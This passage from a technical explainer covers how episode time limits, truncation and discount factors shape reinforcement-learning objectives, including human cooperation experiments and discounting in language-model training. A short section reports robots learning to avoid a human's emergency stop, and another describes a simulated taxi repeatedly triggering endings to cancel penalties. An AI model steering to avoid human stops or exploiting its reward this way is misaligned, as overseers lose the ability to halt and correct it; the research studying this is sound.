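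A designer may want the robot to keep hopping, not dive at step 300. For that purpose, Pardo and colleagues trained a different agent that bootstrapped at the time limit, with γ = 0.99. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, although its training episodes lasted only 200 or 300 steps (200 according to the paper's introduction, 300 according to its account of the experiment). It clearly outperformed standard agents, including one trained on episodes of 1,000 steps.

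An objective's horizon can differ from the length of the episodes that supply the data. The hopping agent's skill lasted thousands of times longer than any of its episodes, but this does not mean training rewarded it for looking two hours ahead. With γ = 0.99, its effective horizon was 100 steps, less than a second of simulated time. That horizon moved with the agent, so at every step it had a reason to stay upright for the next hundred. The diving agent lost that reason as its fixed ending approached.

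A second task had no natural ending. A ball had to push a cube onto a target, which then moved somewhere new. Pardo and colleagues trained on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and tested for 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstrapped at the 50-step limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Anyone who uses short episodes to make a system short-sighted has to check whether the program bootstraps at the episode boundary. If it does, short episodes do not shorten the objective, and raising γ lengthens it even if every episode stays the same length.

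### Mistakes that leave no trace

The library now separates the two flags, but a fault anywhere between the environment and the training program can still confuse them. Gou and Lu tested this on Pendulum, a simple balancing task, by relabelling one time limit, 1% of them or all of them as terminations, with three runs for each. Their two checks on the learning curve missed the fault in all nine runs, even though the final network was different every time. When they instead inserted false terminations at 1% of steps, both checks caught all three runs. Keeping a record on each side of the boundary and comparing the two step by step reliably exposed the relabelling.

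The fault may not have mattered much for performance. Across four tasks, 728 runs with faults of all kinds passed the learning-curve checks, and the final policies of 723 of them scored no more than three standard deviations below clean runs. These were simulated tasks with frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that sparse rewards or long horizons could change this result. But a developer who looks only at a learning curve can't tell whether training treated the time limit as a point after which no more reward was possible.

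Implementations of the same algorithm sometimes have different episode limits without anyone noticing. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. The three best versions differed significantly on nine games. Two of them stopped episodes at 108,000 frames, while the other allowed longer ones. When the researchers set the same cap for all three, the significant differences disappeared on three of the nine games. The average score of the version that had allowed longer episodes fell from about 2.1 million to 0.85 million on Atlantis and rose from −13.4 to −3.0 on Double Dunk.

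Designers also disagree about what counts as a termination. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and a program can end the episode each time the player loses one or only when the game is over. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that this choice can greatly affect performance and that two popular libraries end the episode at each lost life by default while two others do not.

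Time limits can also distort evaluation. A robot arm that runs out of time may be scored as if it would never have finished the task. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls the resulting error "truncation bias" and reports that it makes a policy look worse than it is.

One of the two main remedies for a time limit that is only a convenience is to bootstrap, as Pardo and colleagues do. Sabatini and colleagues did so for legged robots, using an algorithm that reuses old data. An estimate saved when time runs out soon becomes outdated as the policy improves, so they store the last state and recompute its value each time. Together with changes to exploration and to the returns, this let the algorithm match PPO on seven robots. The comparison tested all these changes together, so it does not show how much the time-limit fix contributed.

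The other remedy is to continue the episode past the limit until the remaining discounted reward is negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses γ, the largest reward and a chosen tolerance to calculate how many extra steps this takes, by the same reasoning as the ε-effective horizon.

### When a stop becomes a penalty

A maze robot that receives +1 for every step does best by never leaving the maze. Similarly, an agent with positive rewards still ahead loses them if its episode terminates early, so termination can work as a penalty even if no reward is tied to it.

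How an episode ends matters when the ending is a person's decision to stop the machine. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a 2026 robotics paper, studies robots that learn from a human expert who can trigger an emergency stop. Further training is meant to reduce the need for interventions while keeping the skills of the robot's existing policy. In one experiment, the researchers recorded each stop as a termination and set the added reward to zero throughout. The robot still learned to avoid being stopped, but it drifted away from the original policy and its success rate collapsed.

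*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) records a stop as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the value of the next state stays in the target, so the stop itself does not reduce the robot's return.

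## When a discount and an ending are equivalent, and which one binds

A discount factor and the end of an episode can impose the same limit. If an episode has a constant chance of ending after every step and the agent gets no warning, the agent's expected undiscounted return equals the discounted return of a task that never ends. The two limits differ when the agent knows which step is the last.

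### Discounting as a random ending

Suppose a task continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise stops for good. The agent always receives r₁. It receives r₂ only if the task continues once, which has probability γ, and r₃ only if the task continues twice, which has probability γ². The expected sum of its rewards, with no discounting at all, is

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

This is exactly the discounted return of the endless task.

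Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, extend the argument to any random length. One of their examples is an online platform that does not know when a user's visit will end. The reward at step h counts only in episodes that reach that step, so its weight in the expected sum is P(H ≥ h), the probability that the episode length H is at least h. Different distributions of episode length therefore produce different discounts.

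| How the episode ends | Weights on steps 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- |
| 10% chance after every step | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 |
| Always after step 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| After step 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Half of episodes have a 10% chance after every step, half a 50% chance | 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.43, 0.36 |

A fixed ending is a special case in which the weight stays at 1 and then drops to 0. In the last row, the weight falls by 30% after the first step but by only 16% after the fourth. An agent still running at step 5 is probably in one of the longer-lived episodes, so its horizon has grown. Mandal and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Sozou that different beliefs about the risk of an ending imply different forms of discounting.

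The argument also works in reverse. For any set of weights that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 without ever rising, the drop in weight from one step to the next is the probability that the episode ends between them. Mandal and colleagues also require the weights to have a finite sum, which means the average episode length is finite. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + h) fail this condition.

The proof assumes that the agent's actions do not affect when the episode ends. This assumption fails for a robot escaping a maze, because a better policy gets it out sooner. Mandal and colleagues distinguish their setting from such tasks, where the distribution of episode lengths depends on the policy.

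The equivalence holds only for the average return. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is always 100. With a 1% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted return also averages 100, but its standard deviation is about 99.5. A program that learns from sampled episodes needs many more of them to estimate the average when endings are random, and a risk-averse agent would treat the two tasks differently.

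### A separate discount for each transition

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) puts both limits into one formula by giving each transition its own discount. Each later reward is weighted by the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. If every transition has the same discount γ, this is ordinary discounting. If one transition has a discount of 0, every reward after it has weight 0, so for the return the episode has ended, although the agent may continue from a starting state. White calls this a hard termination, and calls a small positive discount on one transition a soft termination.

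White compared these settings on a simulated taxi that had to pick up and deliver a passenger. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and turning added a further penalty, which doubled with the passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the approach with the fewest turns, ended up facing the wrong way, and scored −8 for the whole trip. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it scored −7.7, because even the small weight on later penalties led it to choose an approach that suited the second half of the journey.

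Where the programmer applies the discount factor of zero also matters. White tried applying it whenever the taxi was at the platform with the passenger in the car, instead of only at the pickup. The taxi picked up the passenger, then repeatedly drove away and came back, because each return to the platform cancelled the penalties for the rest of the journey. An agent that expects future penalties has a reason to bring about an ending, even if the ending achieves nothing else.

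### When the agent knows the last step

The Last Moment problem, by Pardo and colleagues, shows how knowing when the episode ends breaks the equivalence. At each step the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of +1. After a jump it is trapped and gets a reward of −1 at every later step, so the best move is to jump at the end.

Jumping now gives +1 now and −1 at the next step, while jumping one step later gives 0 now and +1 at the next step. Everything after that is the same. The difference in favour of jumping now is 1 − 2γ, so at every step except the last, waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.5.

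If the agent knows the last step, it keeps waiting until it gets there and then jumps, for a reward of 1 and no penalties. This is also the best policy at γ = 1. If there is no last step, the wait never ends. Jumping is then worth

1 − (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

which is 0.33 at γ = 0.4 and −8 at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ below 0.5 jumps at once, and one with γ above 0.5 never jumps.

Suppose two undiscounted tasks both last ten steps on average. In one, the episode always ends after step 10, and an agent that can count steps will jump at step 10 and collect 1. In the other, the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step. Jumping brings +1 followed by an average of nine penalties, so the agent never jumps and collects 0. If a warning came one step before the random ending, the agent would wait for it, jump and collect 1. The tasks differ in whether the agent can tell that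 a step is the last, and an uncertain length matters only because it hides this. A designer who worries about what a system does on its final step can therefore randomise the length of episodes, provided nothing in the observations reveals when the episode will end.

### Known and random endings among people

Economists have tested the same contrast with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection in later rounds.

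In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can therefore affect the last, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the start. With a random ending, there is always a chance of another round, so the threat can still sustain cooperation.

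Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran the comparison with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played for points worth half a cent each and never met the same partner in two matches. In half the sessions, a four-sided die determined after each round whether the match continued, with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, every match lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated, excluding the first three matches, when players were still learning.

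| Round | Random, average 4 rounds | Exactly 4 rounds | Random, average 2 rounds | Exactly 2 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 21.6 | 26.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 19.0 | 19.9 | – |
| 4 | 34.6 | 10.6 | 12.5 | – |

In one-round matches, about 10% of players cooperated in both kinds of session, and about as few cooperated in the last round of matches known to last four rounds. The gap between the groups was already there in round 1, when both could expect the same number of rounds, so the number of rounds alone does not explain it.

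Small changes in payoffs mattered too. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 65 points each, mutual defection 35, and a lone defector 100. If a player who defects once faces defection ever after, cooperating is worth it only when the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or 0.54. In the other version, mutual cooperation paid 75 and mutual defection 45, which lowers the threshold to 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the first version and 18.8% in the second.

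In theory, two perfect reasoners who know their game will last four rounds would never cooperate, yet a third of Dal Bó's students cooperated in the first round. The difference between known and random endings also depends on the form of the game. In later experiments in continuous time, where a player can answer a defection almost at once, cooperation was at least as high with a known ending as with a random one.

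Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared discounting with random ending. One group of students played matches with a 75% chance of another round. A second group always played four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round, then had a 75% chance of each further round with no more shrinking. The expected weight on every round is the same in both designs. In the part of the experiment where cooperation could be sustained, 75% of the first group cooperated in round 1, compared with 53% of the second. The second group also seemed to contain more players who always defected.

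The groups had about 50 students each. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that a difference between the groups does not contradict the theory, which allows several stable outcomes at this continuation probability. But it means that two tasks with identical expected returns can produce different behaviour in learners that are not perfect maximisers. The equivalence is a theorem about the return, so it does not guarantee that training on random endings and training with a discount will produce the same policy.

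### Which limit binds

Suppose that an agent can make a one-off investment, which costs 5 now and pays 1 at every later step. With n later steps, the investment is worth

−5 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ

At γ = 0.8, the payments add up to less than 4 however long the episode lasts, so the agent never invests at a cost of 5. At γ = 0.99, five payments are worth 4.85 and six are worth 5.79, so the agent invests as long as at least six later steps remain. Without discounting, five payments exactly cover the cost and six make a profit.

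| | No ending | Ending after n more steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **γ = 1** | Always invest; nothing limits the horizon, and the return may be infinite | Invest if n is at least 6; only the ending binds |
| **γ below 1** | Invest if γ is above 5/6 (0.83); only the discount binds | Invest if γ is above 5/6 and n is large enough: 14 at γ = 0.85, 8 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 |

When both limits are present, the tighter one mostly determines the total weight on future reward. Over n steps, that total is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is never more than n or 1/(1 − γ). If these two numbers are far apart, the total is close to the smaller one. If they are equal, both limits reduce the total, which is about 63% of either number.

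Relaxing the limit that isn't binding therefore changes almost nothing. For the agent with γ = 0.8, extending the episode from 20 steps to 20 million leaves the investment about as bad as before. For an agent with γ = 0.99 and five steps left, raising γ to 1 only brings the investment to break-even, while one more step would make it profitable at either value of γ.

The tighter limit can also change during an episode, because the ending gets closer while the discount's horizon stays the same distance ahead. In a 100-step episode with γ = 0.9, the agent has 99 later steps at step 1, and the discount keeps the investment's value below 4. At step 92 it has eight later steps, just enough to make the investment worthwhile, and from step 93 on the ending rules the investment out. OpenAI Five had a final horizon of 14 minutes in games of about 45 minutes, so the discount was the tighter limit early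 in the game and the end of the game was the tighter limit in the last few minutes.

### A single reward at the end

Many tasks give a single reward, at the end, for success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) works out what γ does in this case. Its agents have goals such as reaching a target without a collision, and each receives a terminal reward of 1 if it has met its goal and 0 otherwise.

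If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted return is γᴴ times the probability of success. The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies by probability of success stays the same at any γ above 0. With H = 100 and γ = 0.99, every policy's score is 37% of its undiscounted value.

Discounting can still make the task harder to learn. At γ = 0.9, discounting over the same 100 steps shrinks the difference in value between certain success and certain failure to about 0.00003 at the start of the episode, which a program with noisy estimates may not detect.

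The result also requires that there is no other reward. Suppose an action at the first step reduces reward by 0.1 but raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. Without discounting, the expected gain of 0.2 outweighs the loss of 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the gain is worth only 0.07 at the start, so the best policy no longer takes the action.

If an episode can end early, γ can change the best policy even when the only reward comes at the end, because discounting favours earlier rewards. For example, suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time, always at step 100, and another succeeds 60% of the time, always at step 20. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the first policy has the higher expected discounted return when γ is above about 0.995, and the second does when γ is below that.

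| γ | 90% success at step 100 | 60% success at step 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

At γ = 0.99, training would favour the policy that fails four times as often. The ranking flips at a γ of about 0.995.

Adalat and colleagues bound the size of this bias. If no episode lasts more than H steps, the discounted return lies between γᴴ times the probability of success and the probability itself. To keep the gap below a chosen tolerance ξ for every policy, it is enough to set

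γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For H = 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9995, which gives an effective horizon of about 1,950 steps, almost 20 times the longest episode. At γ = 0.99, the gap could be as large as 0.63. The bound is tight, because a policy that always succeeds, but only at step H, reaches it.

The same tolerance, ξ, limits how much discounting can lower the probability of success. The policy with the best discounted return succeeds with a probability at least as high as that return. That return is at least as high as the most successful policy's return, which is within ξ of the most successful policy's probability of success. So with γ = 0.9995 and at most 100 steps, discounting can lower the probability of success by no more than 5 percentage points. A language model's answer usually ends when the model produces a stop marker, so discounting its terminal reward favours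 shorter reasoning. Setting γ = 1 removes this bias.

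## Discounting in language-model training

Developers mostly train language models without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. With γ at 1, the end of the episode is the only limit on how far ahead the objective reaches. A few groups have trained with γ below 1, either to get shorter answers or to divide credit among several attempts at the same task.

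### Steps and episodes for a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. When developers train it on single answers, each token is one action and so one step. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The episode starts at the first token of the answer and ends when the model writes a special end-of-answer token or reaches a maximum length. The reward is usually 0 at every step except the last. The final reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right, or from another model that predicts human preferences.

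In a multi-turn exchange, the model writes a response, receives input such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result, and writes again. The designer can treat either a token or a whole turn as one step, and can end the episode after each turn or after the whole exchange.

A run in which an agent uses tools has the same structure. The model writes a command as ordinary tokens, a search engine or code interpreter carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. If the model receives a single reward based on the final result, the episode covers the whole run.

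The choice of step matters because γ applies once per step. Suppose a run has five turns of 1,000 tokens each and ends with a reward of 1. If γ is 0.99 per turn, the return at the first turn is 0.96. If γ is 0.99 per token, the return at the first token is about 10⁻²².

### The same return for every token

For an answer of T tokens with a single reward R at the end, the return at token t is

G = γ^(T−t) × R

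With γ = 1, the return is R for every token, however long the answer. A policy-gradient method therefore raises or lowers the probability of the opening words, the decisive step in a proof and any filler together.

With γ below 1, the early tokens receive less. The table gives the share of the final reward that reaches the first token.

| γ per token | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
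| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, training on a 1,000-token answer would teach the model a good deal about the last hundred tokens and almost nothing about the beginning, where it often chooses its method. This discount factor is ordinary for a simulated robot, but the time horizon it sets is extremely short for a language model.

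Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, also treats all the tokens of an answer alike. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token in the answer. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the model's update.

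### The end-of-answer token and the token budget

When γ is 1, the hard limits on the time horizon are the end-of-answer token, which the model produces, and the token budget, which the developers set. Yang and colleagues point out that episode length therefore depends on the model's policy and also affects training.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) shows formally how both limits work. Once the model produces the end-of-answer token, the episode moves to a state that gives no further reward. If the model has not produced that token by step H, the token budget, the episode ends anyway and a checking program called the verifier scores the unfinished text. Reaching the budget is therefore a termination, not a truncation, because the return includes no estimate of what the model might have written next. A model that needs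 2,100 tokens to reach the right answer under a budget of 2,048 gets the same reward as it would for nonsense.

Some developers use the budget to shape a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any answer longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff with each round of training. Another method, LCPO, states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. A model trained with LCPO is like a time-aware agent in a gridworld, because it knows roughly when it should finish.

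A token budget that is too tight also stops the model from learning. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a first correct solution. When this ratio is far below 1, almost every answer fails and the rewards carry little information. When it is very large, learning is stable but the model learns less from each round. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient with a budget of 1.5 to 2 times the average.

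Wachi and colleagues also make the reward depend on length without using γ. They give a reward of 1 at every step from the first correct solution to the end of the H-token budget, so a solution at token T earns H − T + 1. With H = 1,000, a solution at token 200 earns 801 and one at token 900 earns 101.

Under their reward, the token budget affects how much accuracy the best policy gives up for speed. Suppose one policy always answers at token 900 and is right 90% of the time, while another always answers at token 200 and is right 60% of the time. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their expected rewards are about 91 and 481, so the less accurate policy scores higher. With a budget of 10,000, they are about 8,191 and 5,881, and the more accurate policy scores higher. Developers who raise the budget only to make room for harder problems would also reduce the penalty for each extra token relative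 to the reward for a correct answer.

### γ and λ

Programs that use PPO have a second setting, λ (lambda), which also lies between 0 and 1. It belongs to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates how much better an action turned out than expected by adding up prediction errors from that step onward. λ reduces the weight of later errors. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) report in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that developers often use PPO on language models with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

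GAE starts from a learned value estimate V, which for a single right-or-wrong reward is roughly the chance that the answer will be correct. At each token, the program computes a surprise, the amount by which the estimate changed:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(next state) − V(current state)

The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus a weighted sum of the later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

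With λ = 0, a token gets credit only for the change in the estimate immediately after it. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate before the token.

Suppose a four-token answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. The estimated chance of success before each token is 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the second token made success likely.

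| Token | Estimate before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With λ = 0, the second token correctly gets most of the credit, but with λ = 1, the first token gets as much credit as the second, although it did not contribute to the reward. This error averages out over many answers, because the same first token will sometimes precede a bad second one. If the value estimates are exact, the average advantage of each token is the same at every λ, and λ affects only how noisy the training signal is.

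Lowering γ, by contrast, changes which answers count as good even when the estimates are exact. If the first token of a 1,000-token answer raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, its average advantage is 0.4 with γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and exact estimates. With γ = 0.95, the average advantage is almost 0 at any λ, because a reward for success 999 steps ahead is discounted to almost nothing.

λ matters more when the estimates are poor. If the program has learned nothing and estimates 0.5 throughout, the only surprise in a correct answer comes at the last token. With λ = 0.95, the share of that surprise that reaches the first of 1,000 tokens is less than 10⁻²². Training can then teach the model directly only about the last few dozen tokens. As the value estimates improve, they carry information about success back towards the beginning, much as value spread across the grid in the experiments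 with short episodes. So a low λ can delay learning about early tokens, but the objective still counts them in full.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that a λ below 1 also affects the length of answers. At λ = 0.95, the weights on the final surprise add up to about 20 across the answer's tokens. PPO averages over the whole answer, so the final surprise contributes about a fifth of its size in a 100-token answer and a fiftieth in a 1,000-token answer. They conclude that PPO favours short answers when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. At λ = 1, this dependence on length disappears, but errors in the value estimates can add up in proportion to answer length, which makes training slower and less stable.

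A smaller loss does not necessarily lead to a preference, because training follows the gradient of the loss and does not choose between answers by comparing their losses. But an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues supports the conclusion. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, so every answer earned −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. A plausible explanation is that a failed answer ends with the end-of-answer token, so penalising the answer makes the model less likely to stop there. Language models can therefore drift towards longer answers even though an objective with γ = 1 does not reward length.

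### Accurate first, then short

Ayoub and colleagues used discounting to shorten answers on purpose. Their theory uses Blackwell optimality, which the mathematician David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is the best policy at every γ between that threshold and 1.

They prove that when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest probability of success, and among the policies that tie for this it has the shortest correct answers on average. The argument uses an approximation. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its correct answers have an average length of L, then for γ close to 1 its discounted return is about

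p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the part that depends on length shrinks towards 0, while any difference in p remains. A more accurate policy therefore scores higher once γ is close enough to 1, however long its answers are. If two policies are equally accurate, they differ only in the length term, and the one with shorter answers scores higher.

The threshold exists if there are finitely many policies to compare. The difference between any two policies' discounted returns is a polynomial in γ, so their ranking can change only a limited number of times. After the last change below γ = 1, the ranking stays fixed as γ rises toward 1.

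Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three policies. Policies A and B always succeed, in either three or four steps. A takes four steps with probability q₁, and B does so with a higher probability q₂. Policy C takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. The table uses p = 0.9, q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.6.

| γ | A: always right, 3.2 steps on average | B: always right, 3.6 steps on average | C: right 90% of the time, 2 steps |
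| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.563 | **0.720** |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.761 | **0.810** |
| 0.95 | **0.893** | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | **0.978** | 0.974 | 0.891 |
| 1 | **1** | **1** | 0.900 |

Policy A is better than policy B at every γ strictly between 0 and 1 because it reaches the same success sooner. At γ = 1 they tie, because the objective no longer rewards finishing sooner. Policy A is better than policy C only when 0.8γ + 0.2γ² > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9155. Below that, discounting favours policy C, which fails a tenth of the time.

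For real answers the threshold is much closer to 1. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time in 200 tokens and another is right 92% of the time in 400. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9999. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but gives little practical help in finding it, because Ayoub and colleagues' general bound depends on the number of possible states. For a language model, the states are all the token sequences it could write, so the bound is indistinguishable from 1.

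Adalat and colleagues' bound on the bias from discounting is more useful here because it allows a small loss. For answers of up to 4,096 tokens, if γ is at least 0.99999, discounting lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

The requirement of finitely many policies also matters, because a network's probabilities can vary continuously and so it can represent infinitely many policies. If accuracy rises ever more slowly as answers get longer and then levels off, the best length at any γ below 1 is slightly shorter than the length at which accuracy peaks. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as they use it after training, when it always picks the most probable token. Only finitely many such policies exist within a fixed token budget.

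### What happened in the experiments

In training, Ayoub and colleagues gave each answer the reward

γ^K × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning part of the answer. They did not discount the final answer or the formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model occasionally dropped required tags or left zeros off long numbers.

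Under this formula, every token in an answer still receives the same return, so the discount only penalizes length and does not reduce the credit of early tokens relative to late ones. Suppose four sampled answers to a question are all correct and contain 200, 300, 400 and 500 reasoning tokens. Without a discount, GRPO gives all four an advantage of 0. With γ = 0.999, the discounted rewards are 0.82, 0.74, 0.67 and 0.61, and the advantages are +1.39, +0.40, −0.49 and −1.30. Training then makes the two longest answers less likely, even though they are correct.

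That pressure can be too strong. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model whose policy changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They therefore penalized the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself, which they updated regularly.

They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with and without discounting. For each model and dataset, they tried several values of γ, kept those whose accuracy in training was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest answers. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the other test sets contain harder competition or technical problems. They trained the models in the last eight rows on a separate collection of maths problems.

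| Model and test set | Accuracy at γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy with discount (%) | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
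| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers were shorter with discounting in all twelve comparisons, by 13% to 43%, and accuracy was nearly unchanged in most. The large gains on AMC 2023 are weak evidence that discounting improves reasoning, because that test has only 40 problems, so a ten-point gain is only four problems. The researchers also adjusted the number of sampled answers where necessary so that both methods trained on a similar number of tokens, so a model with shorter answers may have had more attempts at each problem.

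Ayoub and colleagues also varied γ while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Smaller values reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy, as expected from the three-policy example. Answers averaged under 1,300 tokens in all the main comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Objections to discounting

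Fatemi and colleagues also want shorter answers, but advise against using γ to get them, partly because it makes value estimates harder to learn. With γ = 1, the correct estimate for an answer that is certain to succeed is 1 at every token. With γ = 0.99, it rises from 0.00004 to 1 over 1,000 tokens, so the program must learn how many tokens remain as well as how likely success is. They expect this to make training worse.

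They also object that if a problem needs a chain of reasoning longer than the effective horizon, the model may get too little signal from the correct answer to learn to reach it. They recommend setting λ below 1 instead.

Ayoub and colleagues use GRPO, which takes the group average as its baseline and learns no value estimate, so the value-estimate objection does not apply to their experiments. The objection about the horizon does apply, and they address it by searching for the smallest γ that leaves training accuracy intact. This preserves accuracy on the kinds of problem in the training set but may not do so on harder ones.

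Fatemi and colleagues consider a fixed penalty per token even worse than a discount, since the model may stop early to avoid the penalty without solving the problem. Ayoub and colleagues treat small penalties and discounting as equivalent when γ is close to 1. However, a discount reduces only the reward for a correct answer, while a penalty also lowers the return from a failed attempt. Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens and the model solves it 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the expected return from trying is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so giving up at once is better. With γ = 0.9999, the expected return from trying is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and the return from giving up is 0. Trying is also better under a small enough penalty, but how small it must be depends on the hardest problem that the developers want the model to attempt.

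Fatemi and colleagues' own method for shortening answers gives already trained reasoning models a second round of PPO on problems they sometimes solve. Training on only eight maths problems cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length over four test sets from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens and raised its average accuracy from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from one science and engineering test, while accuracy on the three maths tests fell by 1 to 3 points. So this method also seems to slightly reduce accuracy on the kind of problem used in training.

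### Discounting by the turn

When a step is a whole turn, γ can be much lower without wiping out the reward. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learned whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns and moved the model towards the number that binary search needs. (The paper gives this as log₂ 50, or about 5.6. A perfect binary search takes at most 6 guesses and 4.9 on average.)

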